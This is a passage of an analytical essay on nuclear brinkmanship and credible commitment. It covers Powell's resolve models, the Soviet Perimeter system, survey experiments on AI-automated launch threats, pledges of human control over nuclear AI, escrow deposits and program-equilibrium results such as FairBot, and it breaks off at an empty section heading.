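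General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, spoke at a conference in Havana in January 1992 attended by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary. Gribkov revealed that the Lunas had had nuclear warheads and said that Pliyev had had authority to use them against an invasion. Soviet documents that emerged later showed the unsigned order, the bans of October and the much larger stock of cruise-missile warheads.

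No one can quantify the risk that an invasion would have turned nuclear, but it was higher than American planners had reason to think. The hidden warheads could not deter them, as in the second row of the table, and Kennedy avoided an invasion for other reasons. Soviet leaders had shipped the weapons in secret to avoid provoking the United States before the long-range missiles were ready. After Kennedy announced the discovery of those missiles, revealing the short-range weapons might have strengthened deterrence, but it might also have given the Americans a reason to strike those weapons first.

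Leaders did respond to dangers they could see. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) cites a study of the crisis by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deliberately starting it. They accepted some risk of this and consciously used it to pressure the Soviets. Trachtenberg doubted that this was brinkmanship, because the officials were not eager to outbid their opponents. Powell replies that the theory requires only that leaders dislike backing down more than they dislike the next increase in risk.

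### Two sides with private resolve

In a crisis, both sides can raise the danger that the critical-risk calculation takes as given. Robert Powell, an American political scientist, modelled this as a contest in which each state repeatedly chooses between quitting and accepting more risk. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail.

If both states know which of them is more resolved, there is no crisis. Suppose A would accept a risk of 20% and B only 10%. B knows that A will always go further, so B would gain nothing by first running a risk of 5% and gives way at once. B does not need to know the exact figures. Crises arise when each state thinks it may well be the more resolved.

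Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, found that the less resolved state sometimes prevails in brinkmanship, though many writers had assumed that the more resolved one would win. Beliefs can produce this result. Suppose a state can either yield now and lose 1, or take one more step that carries a 5% risk of disaster and yield afterward if the other side still refuses to back down.

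- A would lose 5 in a disaster, so its critical risk is 20%. The step is worth taking if A thinks there is at least a 21% chance that B will back down. A believes that the chance is 10%, so A yields.
- B would lose 10 in a disaster, so its critical risk is 10%. B needs a chance of at least 47% that A will back down. B believes that the chance is 60%, so B is ready to take the step.

B prevails because A overestimates B and B does not overestimate A. Without that mistake, A would escalate too instead of conceding quickly, and the contest would become dangerous. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that reducing misperception can destabilise a crisis, and that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and lower its expected payoff.

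A result in Kenkel and Schram's *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (2024) seems to contradict this. They proved that in a very broad class of these "contests of nerves", a more resolved actor takes greater risks and does better on average. But they compare possible types of the same actor, whose resolve the opponent cannot see. Given what B believes about A, a more resolved A does at least as well as a less resolved A. This doesn't rule out A losing to a B that is less resolved than A but has different beliefs.

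In their illustration, a defender can answer a challenge with a cautious move or a bold one. The cautious move carries a 5% risk of war and otherwise secures 40% of the disputed asset, while the bold move carries a 20% risk and otherwise secures 75%. War is worth −2 to a less resolved defender, who expects 0.28 from the cautious move and 0.20 from the bold one. It is worth −1 to a more resolved defender, who expects 0.33 and 0.40. Only the more resolved defender chooses the bold move, so her opponent can infer her resolve from the risk she takes.

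That inference can fail when the moves themselves are burdensome to carry out. In Kenkel and Schram's second example, the cautious move is much less burdensome for a more resolved defender than for a less resolved one, but the difference is smaller for the bold move. As a result, the more resolved defender chooses the cautious move and the less resolved one chooses the bold move. Blockades, airlifts and arms shipments are all burdensome too, and governments use them partly for their direct effects. Kenkel and Schram argue that Western states arm Ukraine because the weapons help it to fight, not because they expect Russia to be frightened into backing down. A Russian government that treated the shipments purely as a display of resolve would misread them.

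### Risk and the use of force

In Powell's early models, military strength plays almost no part, because states compete only in their willingness to bear risk. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) gives strength a larger role. In its model, a challenger who uses more force is more likely to win the fighting but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

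The model also makes the stability-instability paradox precise. If each extra unit of force adds a lot of nuclear risk, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence but more likely at lower levels. *Threading the Needle* (2025) addresses the same trade-off in its account of coercion in nuclear crises, arguing that a challenger needs a limited conventional option that can succeed without crossing the level of escalation it wants to avoid.

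More force does not always mean more nuclear risk, however. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that the danger grows with the length of a war, because a longer war gives more opportunities for accidents and misread attacks. Evenly matched armies fight for longer. If the defender wins a conventional war with probability p, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

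n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))),

where n measures how accident-prone the conflict is and α how quickly conventional wars end. If n and α are equal, the chance is 20% when the two sides are evenly matched and about 8% when one side has a 90% chance of winning. A weak defender who builds up to parity therefore raises the risk, and one who builds well beyond parity lowers it again.

Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly, when Powell's model predicts restraint. A short, overwhelming operation left little time for things to go wrong. Powell's model better fits the restraint in the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. The two models conflict on how an opponent should judge the danger, since a large attacking force could mean a high risk of escalation or a war that will soon be over.

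### Whether leaders can leave the decision to chance

Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022/23) that an accident in a crisis does not usually start a nuclear war by itself. Unless launch is automatic, a leader still has to decide to use the weapons, and a rational leader will not, however many accidents there have been. They therefore ask where the risk comes from.

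They trace the risk to human psychology and distinguish three sources. Accidents can provoke a leader to overreact. Leaders differ in self-control, so humiliation or anger may push one leader to attack when another would hold back. And a leader may lose control of other people, as when Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2, and then misjudge what the other side meant by its actions. In each case somebody still makes a choice, but nobody can be sure beforehand what it will be.

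On this account, the opponent has to estimate both the chance of a serious incident and the chance that the committer would respond to one by escalating to nuclear war. If he puts these at 50% and 20%, he perceives an overall risk of 10%, which is exactly his critical risk. If he believes she is calm enough to escalate only one time in ten, he perceives a risk of only 5% from the same military manoeuvres and holds firm. Each side may also think itself sensible and the other unstable, in which case both would perceive more danger than either leader's real temperament creates.

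Pauly and McDermott say that Schelling's theory leaves people out. This is partly unfair, since Schelling listed panic, misjudgement and the emotional limits of decision makers among the causes of inadvertent war. But he also warned against trying to keep an opponent guessing about one's motives, because the opponent would expect a leader with a free choice to hold back. In Pauly and McDermott's account, a leader with a free choice can still frighten an opponent who doubts that the leader will choose rationally. The practical difficulty is that an opponent can see ships and aircraft much more easily than he can judge a leader's self-control. McDermott (2026) adds that new weapons, including hypersonic missiles and those that use artificial intelligence, increase the time pressure on leaders and the danger of misperception.

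### Do nuclear threats coerce?

Two statistical studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions. Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairings of opposed states in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state, and found that nuclear states were no more successful than non-nuclear states.

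Kroenig's explanation is that a state with a superior arsenal could destroy some of its enemy's weapons and so suffer less in a war. In the earlier example, halving the loss from disaster, from 10 to 5, would double the critical risk from 1/10 to 1/5. Pauly and McDermott object that a state trying to disarm its enemy may fail, or may frighten the enemy into attacking first. Missile defence offers the same advantage, and Powell concluded that it would make a weaker nuclear state more likely to back down. But he also concluded that unless the defence was extremely effective, it would raise the risk of a nuclear strike on the United States, because American leaders would press harder in a crisis.

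In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works if the committer can either take what she wants by force or make resistance too painful. Nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and threats to use them as punishment are hard to believe. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude from statistics and case studies that nuclear weapons are useful for little beyond self-defence (recounted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026).

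The critical-risk calculation suggests why brinkmanship might not rescue such threats. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a government that gives in to a compellent threat does so visibly, which is humiliating and may weaken it against later demands. If that raises its loss from yielding from 1 to 3, its critical risk rises from 10% to 30%. The committer shares any risk she creates, so if she is unwilling to go above 10%, she cannot make the opponent yield, even if he perceives the danger perfectly. In deterrence, the same figures give the committer the advantage, because she is usually the one defending what she already has.

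The two studies also measure different things. Kroenig records which side achieved its aims in a crisis, which a state can do by defending the status quo. Sechser and Fuhrmann record whether demands for change succeeded, many of them in disputes without a nuclear opponent. Nuclear weapons could therefore help states defend the status quo in crises but do little to help them get their demands met.

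Neither study can easily count the disputes that never became crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists this selection problem among the main obstacles to research on the subject, along with choosing cases and working out what would otherwise have happened. In Powell's model, when everyone knows which side is more resolved, the less resolved side gives way before a crisis begins, so the clearest effects of nuclear weapons could leave no crisis to record. That possibility weakens the sceptics' evidence, but it doesn't establish that such concessions are common.

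## Threats carried out by machines

Pauly and McDermott's objection to brinkmanship, that a leader still has to choose to launch, does not apply when the launch is automatic. A computer program checks for a condition and acts when the condition holds, without comparing costs unless its programmers have built that in.

An automated launch system resembles the visible minimum in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment in Jena, where the computer prevented responders from accepting less than the minimum they had set. The proposers saw that minimum and knew that nobody could change it, whereas a government that hears of an automated launch system has to take both the rule and the machine on trust.

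A driver who throws away his steering wheel commits himself in a way the other driver can see. An automatic launch system does nothing until it is triggered, so a system on standby looks the same from outside as one that is switched off or was never built. Waiting does not help the opponent tell them apart. Suppose he puts the chance that the system is on at 30% and never crosses the line that would trigger it. He would expect silence in all three cases, so after ten quiet years his estimate should still be 30%, or slightly lower if he thinks a live system might have gone off by accident. He could find out by crossing the line, but that would risk the launch he wants to avoid. Even an inspector who found the system running at noon would learn little about its state an hour later.

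### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. A computer linked to sensors across the United States would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. Kahn used the idea to test what people wanted from a deterrent. The machine would be frightening and almost certain to act, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill everyone and nobody could intervene.

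In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has a machine that carries out its threat automatically. Strangelove, the American president's scientific adviser, admires it because its automatic process "rules out human meddling". *The dead hand* (Smith, 2009) quotes his protest that the machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. The Soviet premier had planned to announce it the following Monday, but an American bomber is already on its way.

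The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is real and works, so it fails to deter only because the Soviets did not announce it in time. In real life, the Americans would not have known whether to believe an announcement.

### What Perimeter automated

By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and they responded with a system called Perimeter. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, explained the background in an interview with the American political blog Daily Kos (2009). In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that made the Soviet leadership a target in a nuclear war, and according to Hoffman, Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Soviet leaders would know. Soviet leaders also believed that the new Pershing II missiles could reach Moscow from Germany in six to ten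 minutes.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how the Soviet doomsday system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow, which could then order a launch without further involvement from the general staff. If the station's instruments registered both a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it would transmit an order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting signals that fired the nuclear missiles directly, without any action by crews in the field. A small team at the station would carry out some mechanical procedures, and the rest was automatic.

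According to Hoffman, the Soviet launch system depended on three or four duty officers, who sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They had the power to launch if they established that the leadership had switched the system on, that they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that seismic and other evidence pointed to nuclear strikes. Hoffman says that Soviet planners drew up a version without the officers, the true "Dead Hand", but decided it was too risky to leave the decision to computers.

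A crew that decides can refuse, so it presents an opponent with a very different threat from a crew that only performs mechanical steps. Soon after the Cold War, the American researcher John Hines asked three Soviet insiders about the automatic version, and they gave conflicting answers.

The National Security Archive's *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts* includes a December 1992 conversation between Hines and General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. Korobushin described a system that would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. Light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied, "The system is not on." The military would activate it only during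 a crisis.

General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chiefs of the general staff on doctrine, remembered it differently. He says in the National Security Archive's *Cold War Interviews* that the idea had existed, but that the military rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports that the third man, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov, said he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, then turned it down on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin, who had told Hines months earlier that the system existed.

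The accounts are consistent if Korobushin was describing the design and the Soviet Union built only the version with a crew. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that there is still disagreement about how Perimeter functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed. So even after its builders began to talk about it, outsiders could not settle how much of it was automatic. If Korobushin was right that the system was normally off, an American who knew the entire design in 1984 would still not have known whether it was running on a given day.

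A test can sometimes show an opponent what a machine does, but the opponent may not recognize the demonstration. According to Blair, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984 and saw nothing remarkable, although the first had relayed a launch order to the second in a full exercise of the system.

### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

In a conversation on American public radio published by KPBS (2009), Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who had interviewed many former officials about Perimeter, offered three explanations for its secrecy. The first was that Soviet officials were secretive in general and did not even tell their own arms negotiators about it. The second was that they had reason to fear the Americans would disable, trick or destroy a system they knew about. The third was that Perimeter was meant mainly to restrain Soviet leaders,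 rather than to deter the United States. Without it, those leaders might launch on a false warning because they thought they had only ten minutes to act.

Perimeter could make a leader less likely to launch on a false warning. Suppose that if he waits and the attack is real, he will be unable to retaliate. If he considers that exactly as bad as starting a war by mistake, he will launch on any warning he thinks is more than 50% likely to be true. If Perimeter gives him a 90% chance of retaliating even after his death, waiting leaves only a 10% chance that he will be unable to retaliate against a real attack, so he should launch only if he is more than about 91% sure the attack is real.

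As a source of reassurance to Soviet leaders, Perimeter was hardly a commitment at all. It gave them the extra option of waiting, which could help them even if nobody else knew about it. Secrecy therefore did not make the system less reassuring.

By keeping Perimeter secret, the Soviet Union lost whatever the system might have added to deterrence. An American planner who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had a reason to consider it in a crisis, and Perimeter could not deter him if he had never heard of it. George Shultz, secretary of state when the system came into service, was not told of it, according to Thompson. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications expert who had worked on Perimeter, came to think that his government should have made it public, and Hoffman agrees.

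Thompson thinks that Perimeter made the world safer overall, while Hoffman thinks that keeping it secret made the world more dangerous. Both can be right, because Thompson is considering the Soviet launches on false warnings that Perimeter may have prevented, and Hoffman the American attacks that a secret system could not deter. Announcing the system would have reduced the risk of an American attack without raising the risk of a mistaken Soviet launch, unless the announcement helped the Americans sabotage it. Fear of sabotage must therefore be the main reason a government would hide such a machine. Hoffman also thinks this fear was a likely motive, but admits he has no proof. The United States faced a similar choice over the airborne command posts that would have ordered retaliation if Washington were destroyed, and it told the Soviets about them.

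The Soviet Union publicised a commitment it had not made. Danilevich told Hines that officials at every level had proclaimed that a single American nuclear weapon would bring a full nuclear response. He called these statements propaganda and said that if the Americans had used one weapon, Soviet leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

Revealing Perimeter might not have convinced the Americans either. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." If he found the idea hard to believe long after the Cold War, an American official who heard it from Moscow in 1985 could easily have taken it for another boast.

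### The Estonia experiments

Perimeter was a defensive system, built to retaliate for an attack on its own country. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also help an aggressor. In their survey experiments, respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin, still in power, had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

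In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support British forces joining other NATO forces in crossing it. They also judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back.

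The table shows how the automated threat compared with the human one.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both threats |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
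| Perceived chance of an accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening Russia seemed, support for military spending, or opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to increase all three, and suggest that any nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

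The first version of the survey stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording exaggerated the contrast, since a real system might include an override, so they removed it from the second and third studies. The effect on credibility persisted among the public after this change, but the estimated effect on willingness to back down became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

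The members of Parliament showed the opposite pattern. They thought nuclear use equally likely under both threats but were less willing to defy the automated one. Because the sample was small, each of them read both versions in random order, whereas each member of the public read only one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure how likely nuclear use was with a new technology, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. If the second explanation is right, automation helped the aggressor by giving his opponents an excuse to back down, regardless of how likely the machine was to fire.

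The public's fear of accidents complicates the result on credibility. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. NATO's critical risk concerns only the extra danger that comes from defiance, so a danger it faces either way gives it little reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might still encourage a target to give way. This makes sense if giving way would end the danger, for example because Russia would then switch the system off. If Russia would leave it running, NATO could concede Estonia and still suffer the accident.

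A more basic limit is that the experiments compare a verified automated threat with a verified human one. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order to the Russian military, and the automated version added that they had confirmed the launch system was turned on. Respondents therefore did not have to judge whether the machine existed, worked or was running, which an outsider could not have known about Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to test both threats in a strong form, and they leave the effect of doubt to later research.

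### Bluffing about a machine

Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that if automated threats bring an advantage, governments have a reason to claim they have such systems without taking the risk of building them. The opponent also knows that political leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, so a true claim sounds like a bluff. A government could reduce the doubt by disclosing its source code, but it is unlikely to because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

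They nevertheless list several reasons why an opponent might believe the claim. Recent progress in AI makes the claim technically plausible. A government that is losing a war may seem desperate enough to take the risk, and an autocrat who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine to them. A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages may confirm or refute the claim.

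Some of this evidence does not help distinguish real machines from invented ones. A government that is losing a war has a strong reason to automate its threat and an equally strong reason to pretend that it has. Technical plausibility makes both true and false claims easier to believe. A leader's reputation offers some protection against a bluff, but only if the bluff might be exposed, and the surest way to expose it is again to cross the line. Intelligence is the most useful evidence listed because it concerns the machine itself.

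Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim can work even if the opponent is not certain it is true, and the arithmetic of brinkmanship supports them. If a live system would certainly launch if defied, an opponent with a critical risk of 10% should yield as soon as he thinks the claim more than 10% likely to be true. But he would then keep yielding as long as there were fewer than nine false claims for every true one, so many governments could bluff successfully. Each further bluff would make him less likely to believe the next claim. Once he stopped yielding, a government with a real machine would face the danger of accidents and gain nothing from its threat.

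They also say their survey results suggest that a reasonable non-zero probability that the system exists might be enough to make a target consider backing down. The experiments cannot show this, because they never varied that probability. As a rough guide, suppose people would raise their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by 12 points if they were sure the machine existed, and would treat a false claim as an ordinary threat by Putin. People who gave the claim even odds would then raise their estimate by about six points. The real effect could be smaller if suspecting a lie made them doubt the rest of the threat too.

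Schwartz and Horowitz also see the politicians' result as a sign that automated threats may be hard to make credible. But the result is weak evidence about bluffing, because the politicians had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. Unless they disregarded this, they believed that Russia had automated the launch but doubted that automation made a launch more likely.

### False alarms and overrides

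When a machine launches without a human decision, nobody is there to notice a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Horowitz observes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

American officers faced false warnings of a Soviet attack in June 1980. Duty officers at several command centres had two sets of displays, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). One showed direct data from some of the sensors, and the other showed an analysis of all the data by NORAD, the North American air defence command. The centres held a conference call at any sign of a threat. An officer could therefore check the analysis against at least some of the sensor data and ask colleagues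 what they saw.

Someone with the power to stop the launch can prevent one caused by a false alarm, but can also stop a correct one. By then the leader will have every reason to want it stopped. An opponent who expects this faces much the same threat as before the machine was built.

How much a committer loses by keeping an override depends on how the opponent thinks she will use it. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that she gains 1 if the opponent yields and loses 10 in a disaster, and that his critical risk is 10%. Suppose also that a fully automatic system has a 5% chance of going off by mistake during the crisis. With that system, she averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 if he yields. With an officer who would catch nine out of ten false alarms, the chance of an accident falls to 0.5% and her average rises to about 0.95.

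If the opponent thinks the officer would also block a real retaliation 80% of the time, crossing the line still carries a 20% risk of retaliation, and he yields. At 95%, the risk falls to 5% and he crosses the line. The committer would like an override that works only against false alarms. She might give it to someone who sees the sensor data but takes no orders from her, which is close to Hoffman's description of the Perimeter crew. She would then have to convince the opponent that this person would carry out a genuine launch order, the same problem as with the agent with sealed orders.

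An override can also fail to prevent accidents. Horowitz describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and stop looking for its errors, and warns that a future Petrov might accept what the system reports. The danger is greatest when people think a new technology works better than it does. A warning system based on machine learning would have to train on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. An officer with the right to intervene might also not have time to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes.

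A government can reduce the danger by leaving the system off until a crisis, as Korobushin said the Soviet military did. But a warning is most likely to look genuine during a crisis, and Blair thought that the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter clearly rose then. RAND lists a false indication of attack from the Russian system as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. If the system is normally off, the opponent must also learn when it has been switched on, and a government that announces this during a crisis does so when it would gain most from a bluff.

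### Pledges of human control

Several nuclear powers have promised not to automate the decision to launch. France, Britain and the United States made this kind of commitment in 2022, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

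Without such an explanation, outsiders cannot say what would count as a breach. Bessent's wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but a human may count as "involved" while doing very little. Perimeter would have met this standard, since even in Blair's account a small team had to carry out some of the steps. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, similarly objects that all promises to keep a "human in the loop" lack agreed definitions and any means of holding a government to account. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to commit formally to effective human control, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and allow independent audits.

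Even with a clear definition, outsiders would still have to check a government's claims about its system. A government that makes an automated threat has to show that no human can stop the launch, and one that pledges human control has to show that a human always can. In both cases, outsiders need to know what a secret system would do in a situation that has not arisen. To verify a pledge of human control, they would have to confirm that the software cannot launch without a person and that nobody will change this later. They would also have to judge whether that person would question the machine or approve whatever it recommended. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that compliance with a ban on automated launch might be impossible to verify, but they favour one because governments would have more to lose by breaking a public commitment, especially one they had also written into domestic law.

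Such a ban would work better against automation meant to coerce a government's neighbours than against automation meant to reassure its own leaders. A government that wants only reassurance can sign the pledge and build a system like Perimeter in secret. One that wants to coerce its neighbours has to tell them about the system, and so announce that it is breaking its word. Other governments could then impose sanctions without inspecting its computers, even if the machine turned out to be a bluff.

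## Ways to make a commitment readable, and their limits

Most committers have an easier task than a government with a secret launch system. They can make their commitments readable in several ways, which differ in what the opponent can check.

### Deposits with a third party

The seller in Schelling's example may not know how much the buyer has staked on his bet. Suppose the buyer instead deposits $5,000 with an escrow agent, an independent party who holds assets under agreed instructions. The agent must give the money to a charity if the house sells for more than $16,000, and return it otherwise. The seller can read the instructions and confirm that the agent has the money. He no longer has to judge whether the buyer is bluffing, because the buyer will lose the deposit if he pays more than $16,000, whatever he originally intended.

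The seller may still try to get around the deposit by asking the agent to release it, although the charity would have a reason to object. He and the buyer could also record a price of $16,000 and settle another $1,000 in cash, so the deposit binds him only to the extent that the agent can find out the real price.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a much larger deposit, made to support a promise. They worry that the United States might develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. To reassure these rivals, the United States could hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit the assets if it ever used its advantage to threaten another country's survival.

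If the holder returns the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that its owner can keep using, such as AI chips housed in a foreign jurisdiction and operated remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. The deposit must also be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise, and powerful AI might make today's fortunes small by comparison. A country with overwhelming military power might also take its deposit back by force. If the holder would destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, the aggressor would have to strike the holder and the victim at the same time.

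### Programs that read each other

A deposit lets the opponent check the size of a penalty, while a computer program can let him check the whole rule the committer will follow. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1. In Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, the players submit programs to a shared computer instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program can read the text of the other before it selects an action. Suppose both players submit this one:

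    IF the other program's text is the same as mine
    THEN cooperate
    ELSE defect

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program defects, which leaves B with at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so this is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In chicken, a driver whose opponent goes straight can get no more than −1. Both drivers can therefore get 0 by submitting a program that swerves if the texts match and goes straight otherwise, although mutual swerving is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game. But the theorem equally allows outcomes in which A always gives way to B, or B to A, so reading each other's programs lets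 the players trust an agreement but doesn't determine which one they reach.

Exact matching is fragile because a single extra space in B's program makes the texts differ, even though the programs mean the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player then gets 1 instead of 2. In chicken, both cars go straight and each driver loses 10. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a population of programs that require an exact match would split into hostile cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance.

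Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find that proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem it therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages. Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026)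 proves it in a form that a computer can check.

Proofs are hard to find when the other program is difficult to interpret. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the proof with a simulation. Its program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates what the other program does against it and copies that action. When players A and B both submit this program, A's copy may simulate B's, which may simulate A's, and so on. With a 5% chance of stopping at each step, the chain has 20 links on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies that action, so both players cooperate. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.10, less than the 2 from cooperating.

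This program can simply run its opponent, without analysing its code. But with three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the simulations could multiply without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines when they stop simulating. They also prove that simulation without shared randomness cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

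### Commitments that depend on other commitments

People made conditional commitments long before they could write them as programs. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this circularity by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the action it produces. If the shops post prices of $500 and $480 and each promises to undercut the other's posted price by $50, the first sells at $430 and the second at $450.

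In their example of a useful conditional commitment, each spouse in a divorce may hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 2 each, and one who switches to a tough lawyer gets 1. The lawyers have to know each other's type, which a secret contract would prevent.

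Kalai and colleagues proved that in any two-player game, a suitable set of commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold her to. Each player can still choose to play the original game without a device. As with programs, the result doesn't determine how the players divide the gains. Those gains can also come at an outsider's expense. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none gains by cutting its own, and customers may end up paying the monopoly price.

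Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that these schemes require the parties to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. In their alternative, each party proposes only its own next action. Everyone sees the proposals and then decides whether to commit. If all agree, the system enforces the proposals, and if anyone refuses, everyone chooses freely. The parties need to check much less, but they have to trust the system that enforces the deal. They also can't use the system to make a threat, because a refusal leaves nobody bound.

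### Disclosing a secret only to a committed opponent

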